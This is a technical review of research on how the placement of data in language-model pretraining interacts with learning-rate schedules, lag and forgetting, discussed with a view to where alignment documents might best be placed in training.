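The researchers explain the reversal with a simplified mathematical model in which the loss is a quadratic bowl. Some weights matter for both web text and maths, some only for maths, and some only for web text. The shared weights learn equally well from either kind of data, so when the maths data appears in training affects the final maths loss only through the maths-only weights.

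For a given time s in the run, let R(s) be the total learning rate that the maths receives from then on:

R(s) = ∫ₛᵀ η(t)γ(t) dt

The contribution of one maths-only weight to the expected final loss is then

½λθ₀² e^(−2λR(0)) + ½hλν ∫₀ᵀ η(s)² e^(−2λR(s)) ds

Here θ₀ is the weight's initial distance from its best value, λ is the curvature of the loss, ν is the variance of the gradient noise, and h is the time between updates. The first term is the part of the initial error that training hasn't removed, and the second is noise. Every step, including those on web text, adds noise to the weight, but only later maths steps can remove it.

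At a constant learning rate η, R(0) equals ηαT for every placement that uses the full dose, so the initial error shrinks by the same amount whether the maths comes early or late. Saving all the maths for a pure block at the end is optimal because it makes R(s) as large as possible at every time s, which removes as much of the earlier noise as possible.

A decaying learning rate changes this because the same maths produces larger updates when it comes earlier. The next table gives an invented example with one maths-only weight. The run lasts 10 units of time, maths makes up a quarter of it, and both λ and the peak learning rate are 1. The decaying schedule falls linearly to zero. The last column gives the integral in the noise term.

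| Schedule and placement | Share of the initial squared error left | Noise integral |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, pure maths at the end | 0.7% | 0.55 |
| Constant, 25% maths throughout | 0.7% | 1.99 |
| Decay, pure maths at the end | 54% | 1.79 |
| Decay, 25% maths throughout | 8% | 0.93 |

At a constant learning rate, placing the maths late and mixing it evenly remove the same share of the initial error, but the even mixture leaves more than three times as much noise. When the learning rate decays, the late maths comes when the steps are too small to correct either the initial error or the noise, so the even mixture leaves less of both.

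However, the even mixture isn't the best possible schedule under decay. Moving a little maths earlier gives it a larger learning rate, which removes more of the initial error and more of the noise from before that time, but it also leaves less maths to remove later noise. The researchers prove that the first effect is larger, and pure late maths stops being optimal, if the learning rate has already fallen below about 63% of its peak when the pure maths would begin. Under full-length decay, the learning rate would be at 12%, 27% and 49% of its peak at that point for the dense model's three budgets, so all three meet the condition.

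With further assumptions about the range of curvatures and the noise, the best schedule for a long run has three stages. It begins with web text alone, continues with a mixture and ends with maths alone. In the middle stage, the benefit of moving maths earlier exactly balances the cost, which gives

γ(t) = C η(t)^(−2(b−1)/(b+1))

where C is a constant and b is a number above 1 that depends on the curvatures and noise. The share of maths rises as the learning rate falls. If b is 2, for example, it rises by about 60% each time the rate halves. The pure stage at the end is there because no later maths can remove the noise from the last steps. Neither family of data schedules in the language-model runs has this three-part shape, so the runs support mixing under decay but don't test the full prediction.

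The same model explains why the cooldown should start after the maths begins. The first maths steps have to remove noise that built up during a long stretch of web text, and a high learning rate does this best. The final steps need a lower rate because little time is left to remove the noise they add. The proof requires a small maths budget, a long run and some assumptions about the noise.

This model's loss has only one minimum, as in Luo and colleagues' model of sorted data, so the reversal isn't evidence of path dependence. This model also leaves out a kind of forgetting that could matter for safety data. Its web text adds noise to the maths-only weights but never pulls them away from their best values. Web text about AI systems that misbehave might counteract stories about well-behaved ones, which would make placing those stories early less attractive than the model implies.

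In a separate theory by Zhu and colleagues, the best placement also depends on the batch size. In their model, high-quality data is less noisy but teaches the same task as the rest. If the batch size and learning rate are both constant, the best data should come last. But under one schedule, in which the batch size grows towards the end, the predicted result is the same wherever the good data is placed. An experiment using that schedule would find no effect of position, even though position matters when the batch size is constant.

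### A two-by-two check

The *Index SLM Technical Report* includes a smaller test of how late data interacts with the learning rate. Its four runs used cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without extra curated data at the end. The extra data helped under WSD but slightly lowered the score under cosine.

In a separate comparison of cosine, linear and WSD schedules on a 100-million-parameter model, the final losses were nearly the same and the benchmark scores were close, so the WSD schedule doesn't seem to have a large advantage of its own that could explain the result. The late data had the same position, density and lag under both schedules, but a different learning rate. In the report's illustration of the schedules, the rates fall to a tenth of their peak. If the actual rates did the same and the WSD cooldown was linear, the learning rate over the last 10% of training would average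 about 55% of its peak under WSD and 11% under cosine.

This agrees with the reversal in the maths experiments, but here the total amount of curated data wasn't held fixed. The runs with a late addition saw more of it, so the comparison shows how the benefit of adding curated data late depends on the learning rate schedule, but can't show whether late data beats early data. The report also gives no repeated runs, so the small drop under cosine could be noise. It is safer to conclude that the late data didn't help under cosine than that it did harm.

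### From maths loss to safety behaviour

None of these experiments measured safety. Kotha and Liang's main comparisons and the 2026 joint-schedule study used loss on text from the same source as the special data. This loss falls smoothly as a model gets better at predicting such text. A safety test measures whether the model acts well in situations that the documents may not describe. Its score can change abruptly or reach a floor, and the misalignment rates in Tice and colleagues' base models nearly reached one.

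Their alignment documents still allow a rough comparison. In both the midtraining and continued-pretraining arms, the learning rate fell to zero over the stage that contained the documents, so both resemble matched decay. The dense model's maths results suggest that the denser, later arm should do better, and it did have the lower misalignment rate before post-training. This agreement is encouraging, but the mixture-of-experts results under matched decay were much less clear, and the alignment documents made up a far smaller share of training.

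Placement may matter more when the token budget is smaller. Under full-length decay, the dense model's loss varied by 0.068 across final densities with the 10% budget but by only 0.007 with the 47.75% budget, partly because a smaller budget leaves more room to move the data. Safety documents usually make up a few per cent of a run or less, so the learning-rate schedule could strongly affect which time appears best for using them.

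The constant-rate results are the most useful for separating learning rate from the other factors, but they don't show whether late maths works better because it is denser or because it is more recent. With the 47.75% budget, raising the final density from 60% to 100% also cut the average lag from 8.3 billion tokens to 5 billion, so either change could explain why the pure-maths arm did better. As with the alignment documents, separating the two would take an undiluted block placed earlier in the run.

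The researchers also tested their models as soon as the special data ended. The ranking of Tice and colleagues' aligned arms changed during post-training, so the placement with the lowest loss at the end of pretraining may not have the most durable effect.

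## Moving one block of data through ten positions in training

Density and recency were linked in the maths experiments. Moving one block of undiluted text through a run separates them, because the block has the same size and density at every position. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tried ten positions under each of three learning-rate schedules. The best position depended on the schedule, and under one schedule it came well before the end of training.

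### Ten positions under three schedules

Each model had 610 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens without repeating any. Of these, 45 billion came from a general mixture of web pages, books and papers. The other 5 billion came from a mixture richer in code and formed a single block, which filled a different tenth of training in each run. The researchers then measured the loss on held-out text from the code-rich mixture. Only 30% of that mixture came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and more than half was ordinary web text. But the general mixture had no GitHub text, so the block was each model's only source of it.

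All three schedules warm up over the first tenth of the run. Two then decrease linearly, one to zero and the other to a tenth of the peak. The third, a step schedule, stays at the peak until 70% of the way through the run, then drops in a single step to 1% of the peak.

To find out which parts of training a model retains best, Bergsma and colleagues use what they call the training re-evaluation curve. An ordinary training curve shows the loss on each batch at the time the model trains on it. The re-evaluation curve shows the finished model's loss on the same batches, plotted by when the model trained on them. If B_t is the batch at step t and θ_T are the final weights, the curve is

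L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

The curve was computed on an even blend of the two mixtures, so no stretch of training had harder text than any other. A dip therefore marks batches that the finished model predicts unusually well because of when it trained on them. If the model has kept nothing specific from a batch, its loss on that batch is about as high as on text it has never seen.

Under all three schedules, the code-rich block worked best in the tenth of training where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. With the step schedule, this was before the learning rate dropped. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in conference slides with the same title, say the model retains data best right before the learning rate falls. A developer who relied on the ordinary training loss would have chosen the wrong place for the block, since that loss fell quickly after the drop while the re-evaluation curve rose.

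When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curve turned upwards shortly before the end, but the last tenth still had the lowest average loss of the ten positions. A block much shorter than a tenth might do better slightly before the end, though this sweep didn't test shorter blocks.

The step schedule is a clear exception to the usual belief that a model retains its most recent data best. The model barely learned the last 15 billion tokens because the learning rate was a hundredth of what it had been, so the result doesn't mean it forgot them faster than the 5 billion before them. Weak learning and forgetting look the same on the re-evaluation curve because both leave the loss high.

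The low learning rate also helped the model retain the text it saw just before the drop. Fifteen billion tokens at 1% of the peak rate add up to the same total learning rate as 150 million tokens at the peak. The model had therefore changed little since training on that text, even though it had seen many tokens since. The result doesn't show that a model would retain a well-placed block after 15 billion tokens of training at the peak rate.

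Concentrating the data in one block was also risky. All 30 models beat a model trained only on the general mixture, but under each schedule only the best of the ten positions beat spreading the same data evenly over the whole run.

Loss on held-out general text was highest when the code-rich block replaced general training text at the low point of the curve, which was also the best position for the block. This fits the idea that the curve shows how much text on any subject affects the model at a given point in training.

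### Final weights as a moving average

Measuring a re-evaluation curve requires a finished run, which is too late for planning that run. Bergsma and colleagues therefore predict its shape from the optimiser's settings. Their method starts from the account of weight decay in *Straight to Zero*, an earlier study from the same group. With λ for the strength of weight decay, η_t for the learning rate at step t and u_t for the rescaled gradient, one step is

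θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} − η_t u_t

Writing x_t for −u_t/λ turns this into

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} + η_t λ x_t

This is a moving average. The new weights consist mostly of the old ones, plus a small share, η_t λ, of the latest update. Every later step shrinks that share a little. After the last step, T, the share of update i is

c_i = η_i λ ∏ (1 − η_j λ), with the product taken over all later steps j = i+1, …, T

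These shares, together with whatever remains of the starting weights, add up to 1.

The formula combines two of the factors that a stage-order comparison has to separate. The term η_i λ is larger when the batch's learning rate is higher. The product is larger when less training follows the batch, or when that training uses a lower learning rate. As weight decay approaches zero, the product approaches 1, and an update's relative share depends only on its learning rate. The learning rate then acts as the implicit importance weight that Luo and colleagues used to explain their sorted-data results.

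How quickly old updates fade depends on the timescale

τ = 1/(ηλT)

where η is the peak learning rate. At a constant rate, τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the model averages its updates. The researchers measured 578 re-evaluation curves and found that, for a given schedule, runs with the same τ had curves of very similar shape. It made little difference whether they reached that τ by changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. Batch size matters because, with a fixed number of tokens, larger batches mean fewer steps.

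The number of training tokens per parameter had a smaller effect on the shape, but more tokens per parameter did make the dip shallower. The position of a block may therefore matter less in small models trained for a very long time.

### A worked example

The percentages in the next table are calculated from the formula for c_i, not measured, and assume a run with τ = 0.1 and no warmup. This is close to the real runs in the ten-position sweep, whose settings give a τ of about 0.10, but those runs did use warmup.

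| Part of training | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero | Linear decay to 10% | Step drop at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.7% | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| 50–60% | 1.2% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| 60–70% | 3% | 19% | 17% | 61% |
| 70–80% | 9% | 18% | 19% | 1% |
| 80–90% | 23% | 13% | 18% | 1% |
| 90–100% | 63% | 5% | 13% | 1% |

At a constant rate, the last tenth of the run is one timescale long, so its share is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Under linear decay to zero, the learning rate summed over that tenth is one twentieth as large, so the share falls to 1 − e^(−0.05), or 5%. The share of the tenth from 60% to 70% rises from 3% to 19%, because the updates made after it are much smaller and erase less of it.

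These weights apply to updates and don't measure behaviour. A tenth of training with 5% of the total weight doesn't contribute 5% of a model's honesty or coding ability. A small update to the right parameters could change how a model responds to shutdown more than a large update that mostly improves its spelling.

The step-drop column agrees with the sweep, in which the block worked best just before the drop. In the column for decay to zero, the tenth from 60% to 70% has the largest share and the last tenth has a small one, but in the sweep the block worked best in the last tenth. Something besides the size of the surviving update must make later data more effective.

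### Why old updates become less useful

Bergsma and colleagues explain this with what they call minimiser drift. An update changes the weights in a direction that helps the model predict its batch, given the rest of the model at the time. As the rest of the model keeps changing, so does the direction that would help. An early update can therefore survive in the final weights but no longer help the model predict the text it came from, or even make the prediction worse.

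They add a second factor to account for this. With t now standing for the fraction of training completed, the predicted shape of the re-evaluation curve is

1 − c(t)^p t^m

The factor t^m is close to zero early in training and rises to 1 at the end, so it discounts early updates. The researchers set p to 0.5 and fitted m. A higher m means updates lose their usefulness faster.

In the worked example under decay to zero, the moving average alone puts the low point of the curve about 68% of the way through training. Setting m to 6, a value chosen here for illustration, moves the low point to about 93% and gives the last tenth the lowest average. With m at 5, the ninth tenth would still have a slightly lower average than the last. But 6 is too high for the step schedule, where it would give the last tenth a lower average than the tenth just before the drop. This happens because t^m depends only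 on how much training has been completed and doesn't reflect how little the weights move after the drop. The researchers also found different best values of m when they fitted it to different schedules.

The prediction works well despite this crude clock. They fitted a rule for m, based on τ and tokens per parameter, to models with 111 million parameters. With that rule, the predicted and measured curves had a correlation of about 0.98 for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

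Evidence for drift comes from two models with 3.9 billion parameters, one started from random weights and the other from a trained checkpoint. Both trained on the same data with the same learning-rate schedule, batch size and weight decay, so each batch had the same c_i in both runs. The re-evaluation curve followed the moving average closely for the model that started from the checkpoint, but only near the end for the one that started from random weights, because that model had kept much less from its early batches.

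For any given batch, the two models in this pair have the same dose, lag and learning rate, and differ only in their previous training. What a model has already learned therefore affects how well it retains new text. This is a real effect of position, but it goes against a simple argument for early safety data, because an untrained model retains specific text less well than a trained one, even with the same amount of training afterwards.

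The history of the learning rate had less influence. The researchers compared a warmup-stable-decay schedule with a cyclic one, in which the rate repeatedly falls to zero and rises again. The schedules were identical over the last 20% of training, and after a short transition, the re-evaluation curves over that stretch were identical or nearly so. A model doesn't learn from batches it sees when the rate is zero, so their recency makes no difference. In runs with a cyclic schedule, these batches had about the same loss as unseen text.

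### Late data under high and low final rates

*Straight to Zero* had already shown that a model's fit to its last batches depends on the learning rate at the end of training. The researchers tested finished 610-million-parameter models on their own training batches in the original order. Models with a higher final rate fitted late batches more closely. Models whose rate stayed constant or decayed to 10% of the peak overfitted the last batches. The model whose rate decayed to zero did not, and its loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end.

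This means that the advantage of recency can't be assumed to be the same from one experiment to another. An arm with safety data in its last batches would benefit much more from recency if training ended at a high learning rate than if the rate decayed to zero.

A very low final learning rate could also explain a puzzling result from Llama 3, Meta's family of models. Adding training problems from the GSM8K maths set at the end of pretraining strongly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's performance on held-out GSM8K problems, but didn't improve the 405-billion-parameter model's. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over its last 40 million tokens. At 16 million tokens per batch, that is only about three steps. If weight decay was 0.1, its usual value, those steps account for about a ten-millionth of the total weight in the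 moving average.

That is a plausible reason for the null result, but nobody has retrained the model with a higher rate to check. A model of that size may also have had little left to gain from school maths problems. A null result from such a short stage at such a low rate is almost no evidence about whether late data can work. The same would be true of a null result from adding a few safety documents in the last steps of a run.

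Late stages can also make added data look better than it is. Bergsma and colleagues discuss a study by Parmar and colleagues, who continued training a 15-billion-parameter model called Nemotron-4. Its original schedule had ended with the learning rate at a tenth of its peak. Training on another 300 billion tokens of the same data mixture, with the rate now falling to zero, raised the model's average accuracy from 48.9% to 51.5%. If the researchers had used new data in this stage and compared the result only with the original model, they could have credited the data with gains that came from finishing the cooldown.

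### Retention and usefulness can come apart

The researchers tested their placement rule again on a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had finished pretraining on about 900 billion tokens, with its learning rate decayed to zero. They restarted the learning rate and trained the model on another 18 billion tokens, including a 1.3-billion-token block from a mixture with extra maths. The block either came last or started about 60% of the way through this additional training. The earlier position gave lower loss on held-out maths text at all three peak learning rates they tested.

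Because the learning rate again fell linearly to zero, its average over the block was about ten times as high in the earlier position. The block still did better there than at the end, even though about 6 billion tokens of other training followed it. The gains were small, as expected for a block that made up only 0.14% of the model's training, but their direction was consistent, and they extend the result to a larger model and a different subject.

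The highest of the three peak learning rates gave the deepest dip in the re-evaluation curve, so the model retained its training batches best, but surprisingly it also gave the worst loss on held-out maths text. Even with the block in the better position, the model did worse than before the extra training. It fitted the maths text in the block about as well as the curve predicted, but that fit did not carry over to new maths text.

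The sweep with 610-million-parameter models showed a similar mismatch between schedules. Within one schedule, lower points on the curve marked better positions for the code-rich block, but the same re-evaluation loss under different schedules could correspond to quite different losses on held-out code. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that some schedules may lower the loss by leading models to memorise text and others by helping them learn patterns that generalise, though they did not test this.

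A dip in the re-evaluation curve for alignment documents does not guarantee safe behaviour, because a model could predict safety stories from earlier in training almost perfectly and still fail to act on them.

An early batch could also steer the rest of training and then be forgotten so completely that its re-evaluation loss matches that of unseen text. This possibility matters more for path dependence than the reverse. In Hebbar and Hubinger's first example, the finished model need not remember the text that produced the decisive early feature.

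The moving average can't capture this kind of influence. It gives each update a share of the final weights but treats the updates themselves as fixed. In a real run, each update depends on the current weights, which depend on everything that came before. *Straight to Zero* acknowledges this limitation in a footnote. The omitted dependence produced the pure order effect in the two-batch swap, where the step on A changed the gradient for B. So a low c_i for early data is no evidence against path dependence.

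Other ways of measuring the effect of early data give different answers. Wang and colleagues estimated the influence of training examples with a method that accounts for their order. They found that influence was high during warmup, stayed low for a long stretch, and then gradually rose. Bergsma and colleagues see a conflict with their own finding that early batches have little effect on the final weights. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because an example can influence later learning without leaving the model better at predicting that example.

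Another apparent conflict concerns memorisation. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2023 that training order had little effect on which passages a model could reproduce word for word. Bergsma and colleagues reply that this test may be too coarse to detect smaller differences in loss. That seems reasonable, but it means that a clear pattern in the loss may not appear in what a model writes.

### What the ten positions hold equal

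Within each schedule, the ten runs match on dose, density and total length. Every model trains on 5 billion tokens of code-rich text, which fills each batch while the block lasts, and on 45 billion tokens of general text. The runs match much more closely than in a start-and-continue design, where an earlier start also means a larger dose. But position, lag and learning rate still change together. A block that starts after 10 billion tokens has a lag of 35 billion tokens, and the schedule determines its learning rate.

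The step schedule helps separate the effect of the learning rate from those of position and lag. It holds the rate at its peak from the second tenth of training to the seventh, so differences among those positions must come from position or lag. The rate is also constant over the last three tenths, at 1% of the peak. Between the seventh and eighth positions, the lag shortens by only 5 billion tokens while the rate falls a hundredfold. Placing the block before the drop worked better, so the lower learning rate must have outweighed any benefit from more recent data or a slightly more capable model.

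Another check is to compare the same position under different schedules. A block in the last tenth always has 45 billion tokens before it and none after it, but its average learning rate is 1% of the peak under the step schedule, about 6% under decay to zero and 15% under decay to a tenth. If the last position keeps its lead under all three schedules, a high learning rate can't be the reason. If the lead moves to the last position where the rate was high, as it did under the step schedule, the learning rate is a likely cause. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* uses the same logic in its maths experiments, which compare several schedules with a fixed budget.

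Comparing how the ten positions rank under each schedule is safer than comparing raw losses between schedules. The schedule affects everything a model learns, so models trained with different schedules can differ in their loss on code for reasons unrelated to the code's position. Subtracting the loss of a model trained on an even blend with the same schedule would remove some of that difference.

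Random variation is less of a concern here than in the safety experiments, although the sweep trained only one model for each position and schedule. In *Straight to Zero*, five runs with different random seeds ended with nearly the same validation loss, except at the highest constant learning rate. Those models had only 111 million parameters, but loss averaged over a large body of text is generally much steadier than a misalignment rate measured on a few thousand questions.

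Changing the schedule can't separate the block's position from its lag, the amount of training that follows it. In a run of fixed length, moving the block 5 billion tokens later always leaves 5 billion fewer tokens of training after it.

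## Giving every arm the same amount of training after exposure

To move a block of data without changing its lag, a researcher has to let the length of the run vary. If the block ends after p tokens and the test comes k tokens later, the tested model has trained on p + k tokens. The ten-position sweep kept that sum fixed. An equal-lag test keeps k fixed instead, so a model with a later block has trained on more tokens by the time it is tested.

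The extra training could also affect the result, but a researcher can measure its effect with a matching run of the same length that never includes the block. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the block. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) used such pairs and tested them repeatedly during training, which produced a forgetting curve instead of a single comparison. The arms can still differ in their learning rates.

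### Blurred images and a fixed recovery period

The best-known equal-lag experiments come from image recognition. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) asked whether neural networks have critical periods like those of young animals, in which a temporary sensory deficit does permanent harm. They trained a network to classify small photographs and imitated a cataract by blurring every image for the first part of training. However long the blur lasted, they then trained for another 160 epochs (passes through the dataset) on sharp images. Every arm therefore had the same amount of training on sharp images as a control network that never saw blurred ones.

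Networks whose blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs ended up with much higher error rates than the control, up to three times as high. They had also trained for longer in total, but longer training would normally lower the error rate if it had any effect, so it can't explain the damage.

The learning rate could explain it, however. The rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, apparently without a restart when the blur ended. If so, a network that trained on blurred images for 60 epochs began its recovery at 16% of the starting rate, and one that trained on them for 100 began at 5%. The learning rate summed over the 160 clean epochs shrinks in the same proportion. Every arm had the same number of recovery epochs, but the networks whose blur ended later could change far less during them.

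Other kinds of deficit give some evidence against this explanation. Networks that first trained on upside-down images, or on images with permuted labels, recovered almost completely. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. A low learning rate during recovery therefore doesn't prevent recovery in general. It could still prevent recovery from blur, since a network trained on upside-down images learns about edges and textures and has less to relearn.

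The more direct control repeated the experiment at a constant learning rate of 0.001. The critical period lasted longer, but the pattern of damage was similar. A different type of network, trained on handwritten digits at a constant rate, also had a critical period. The lasting damage therefore still occurs when the arms have the same amount of clean data, the same lag and the same learning rate.

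The 160-epoch test doesn't establish Achille and colleagues' stronger claim that no amount of additional training can overcome the damage. A constant learning rate of 0.001, summed over those epochs, comes to only about a tenth of the control network's total under the decaying schedule. Some of the impaired networks might have kept improving for much longer.

They also moved a 40-epoch stretch of blur to different points in training, which is closer to a stage-order comparison because every arm gets the same amount of blur. The harm was greatest at around epoch 30, and late blur did little or no harm. If only the size of the updates during the blur mattered, the harm should have been greatest at the very start, when the learning rate was highest. Recency can't explain the result either, since it would make late blur the most harmful.

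Achille and colleagues measured the networks' Fisher information, which is roughly how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. After a long period of blurred images, the network relied mainly on its upper layers, and its middle layers remained underdeveloped even when the images were sharp again.

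This is good evidence of path dependence in image classifiers. But it doesn't match Hebbar and Hubinger's picture of a few stable clusters, because the damage increased smoothly with the length of the deficit. Achille and colleagues point out that a network drawn towards a single bad solution should either end up there or escape completely.

The results are also hard to apply to safety data. Blur removes the fine detail from which a network builds its other features, while changes that left those features intact showed no critical period. Learning to prefer one action over another seems closer to learning new labels than to learning to detect edges. If so, a model could learn the preference late without lasting disadvantage. But this is only an analogy, and early documents about AI systems might also shape features that later learning builds on.

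*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. These periods depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to identify the epoch at which a critical period emerges, so that developers can stop using resource-intensive training techniques once the period has passed.

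### Invented facts at three points in pretraining

The closest equivalent for language models is an experiment on factual knowledge in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). Chang, Park and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They resumed training on ordinary text and inserted passages about invented people and institutions, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time, and others only once.

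After the insertion period, every model trained for another 1,500 steps, or about 6.3 billion tokens, without the passages. The ordinary text in these steps was the same for every checkpoint and new to all of them. The arms therefore match on dose, density, lag and the text that follows exposure. They differ in how much training came before exposure and, in the main experiment, in the learning rate.

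The researchers tracked the log probability, ℓ, that the model gave to the correct ending of a sentence about an invented fact. Retainability is the share of the gain that remains t steps after the peak following the last insertion:

R(t) = (ℓ_t − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the whole gain has disappeared. It fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

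R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

The decay constant, a, measures the speed of forgetting. The paper's token estimates imply logarithms to base 10, so a value of 0.25 means the model loses a quarter of the original gain each time the lag grows tenfold. Most of the forgetting therefore happens soon after exposure, and small differences in lag matter far more for recent data than for old data.

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's decay constants for sentences copied from passages it had trained on ten times, word for word.

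| Training condition | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 2,048, each checkpoint's own learning rate | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Batch of 128, each checkpoint's own learning rate | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Batch of 128, same constant learning rate | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

At the normal batch size, the latest checkpoint forgot most slowly. OLMo's learning rate had fallen from 0.00028 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.0001 at the latest, and Chang and colleagues attribute the slower forgetting to this drop. To check this, they trained all three checkpoints at the average of their starting rates, and the latest one no longer forgot more slowly than the others.

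But this check also used a much smaller batch to save computation. The middle row shows that the advantage had already disappeared with the small batch, while the learning rates still differed. (Those runs also started with a fresh optimiser.) So the learning rate may be the reason the latest checkpoint forgot more slowly, but the experiment doesn't show that it was. A constant-rate run at the normal batch size would show whether it was.

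The bottom row is still useful because it compares checkpoints at equal lag and with a matched learning rate. It shows no sign that a more thoroughly trained model remembers exact sentences for longer. On questions that required combining several facts, however, the latest checkpoint forgot somewhat more slowly than the earliest, with decay constants of 0.25 versus 0.28 for repeated passages and 0.22 versus 0.30 for paraphrased ones.

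The immediate gain from each insertion was no larger at later checkpoints either, and this held at a constant learning rate. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a model that started from a trained checkpoint retained early batches better than one that started from random weights. The difference may arise because previous training matters a great deal at the very beginning and much less afterwards. Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint of their 1-billion-parameter model had already been trained on 168 billion tokens, and it learned and forgot so erratically that they left out most of its decay constants.

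### How long is an equal lag?

When the batch size changes, it is unclear whether to measure lag in tokens or in steps. Chang and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate when the gain would disappear. The next table gives these estimates for repeated passages and exact sentences, converted from logarithms, along with the equivalent number of steps.

| Checkpoint | Batch of 2,048 | Batch of 128 |
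|---|---|---|
| 170 billion tokens | 102 billion tokens (24,000 steps) | 8.7 billion tokens (33,000 steps) |
| 500 billion tokens | 105 billion tokens (25,000 steps) | 2.8 billion tokens (11,000 steps) |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 389 billion tokens (93,000 steps) | 4.2 billion tokens (16,000 steps) |

Measured in tokens, a fact's lifetime is 12 to 93 times shorter with the small batch. Measured in steps, the difference is much smaller, and at the earliest checkpoint the fact lasts longer with the small batch. Two arms with different batch sizes can't have the same lag in both tokens and steps. The lifetime estimates are rough because each extrapolates a 1,500-step measurement to at least seven times its length.

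Even when every arm has the same lag, which treatment works better can also depend on how long that lag is. Repeating a passage word for word raised the log probability more than paraphrasing it did, but the model forgot the repeated version faster. By step 2,000, about 1,000 steps after the last insertion, the two were similar. A test soon after exposure would favour repetition, while a later test would show little difference. This can happen with safety data too, as the ranking of Tice and colleagues' aligned arms changed after shared post-training.

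Experiments on privacy show how the learning rate affects forgetting over a given lag. Jagielski and colleagues trained an image classifier with a schedule that cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 60. As with Bergsma and colleagues' step schedule, the model best retained examples it saw just before the cut. Shortly after the cut, it briefly forgot new examples unusually fast, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to temporary instability.

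In contrast, raising or lowering the learning rate for the whole run had no significant effect on forgetting. Forgetting in these classifiers seems to depend on the rate at exposure relative to the rate afterwards. This makes Chang and colleagues' explanation a little less convincing, since their latest checkpoint had a low rate both during and after the insertions. But image classifiers and language models could easily differ in this respect.

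### When an example counts as forgotten

Jagielski and colleagues define an example as forgotten after k steps if an attacker can no longer tell, beyond some chosen success rate, whether it was in the model's training data. The attacker compares a model that trained on the example with one that didn't. This test can detect traces that don't affect ordinary accuracy.

One experiment added a batch of hard-to-classify images, repeated ten times, partway through training. The classifier's accuracy on these images stabilised within about 20,000 steps, as if the classifier had forgotten them completely. Yet at that point, when the attack identified an image as part of the training data, it was still right about 70% of the time. In a stage-order comparison, too, forgetting could look complete when it isn't if the behavioural test is too coarse.

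The researchers tested a speech model with canaries, artificial training examples that an attacker tries to pick out from many similar ones. They measured the attacker's success as exposure, a logarithmic score in which each extra point means a canary is twice as easy to guess. Exposure fell from 14 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after they removed the canaries, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, only slightly above the level for canaries that the model had never trained on.

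In their language-model experiment, they also varied position, inserting canaries made of random tokens 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through a run of about 83,000 steps. Exposure started at about 2 and fell to 1, the guessing level, within 10,000 steps. Position made no clear difference to how quickly the model forgot the canaries, which agrees with Chang and colleagues' results for exact sentences. But the model had only 110 million parameters, and random tokens are an extreme case of text unrelated to the rest of the training data.

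More recently, and at a larger scale, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained six models with 1 billion parameters each, inserting passages, biographies and test questions at different phases of pretraining. It also found that a model can forget sensitive text if training doesn't keep repeating it, so it recommends placing such text early. People who place safety data early hope for the opposite, that it will last. But all six runs appear to be 100 billion tokens long, so the earliest text also has the longest lag. Reciting a passage is also different from having a disposition that the passage helped to form.

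Forgetting isn't guaranteed, even in principle. Jagielski and colleagues built a counterexample with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a set number of groups. Their data had three clusters, but the algorithm could form only two groups, so it had to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. They first trained it on ten points from each outer cluster, with or without one extra point from the middle. Then they added 100 points from each of the three clusters.

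The single early point could change which clusters ended up together, and the 300 later points didn't reverse the change, so this is path dependence in the strong sense. From the final groups alone, an attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the early point had been present. The researchers designed the example to show path dependence, and their large neural networks showed no comparable effect.

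Almost any difference in training leaves some difference in the weights, so a comparison has to test whether that difference has a consistent effect on something that matters. In one study, an attack on a small classifier kept working long after the model had trained on the example, when the attacker knew the exact order of every batch and could replay the training. The example had permanently changed the weights, but the randomness of later batches normally hides this change.

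### A trace that survives mixed training

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a much more systematic trace of training order. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, so that the model couldn't use what it had learned in pretraining, and divided the 16,000 aliases among six datasets. They trained on each dataset for the same number of passes at the same constant learning rate and reset the optimiser between stages, so neither the amount of training on each dataset nor the learning-rate schedule can explain the trace.

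Their probe is a logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary through the space of the model's internal activations. To train it, they asked the model what each alias meant, using a phrasing that did not appear in fine-tuning, and labelled the activations by stage. They then tested the probe on other aliases from the same stages. Memorising which alias belonged to which stage would not help with these, so the probe had to rely on a general sign of early or late training.

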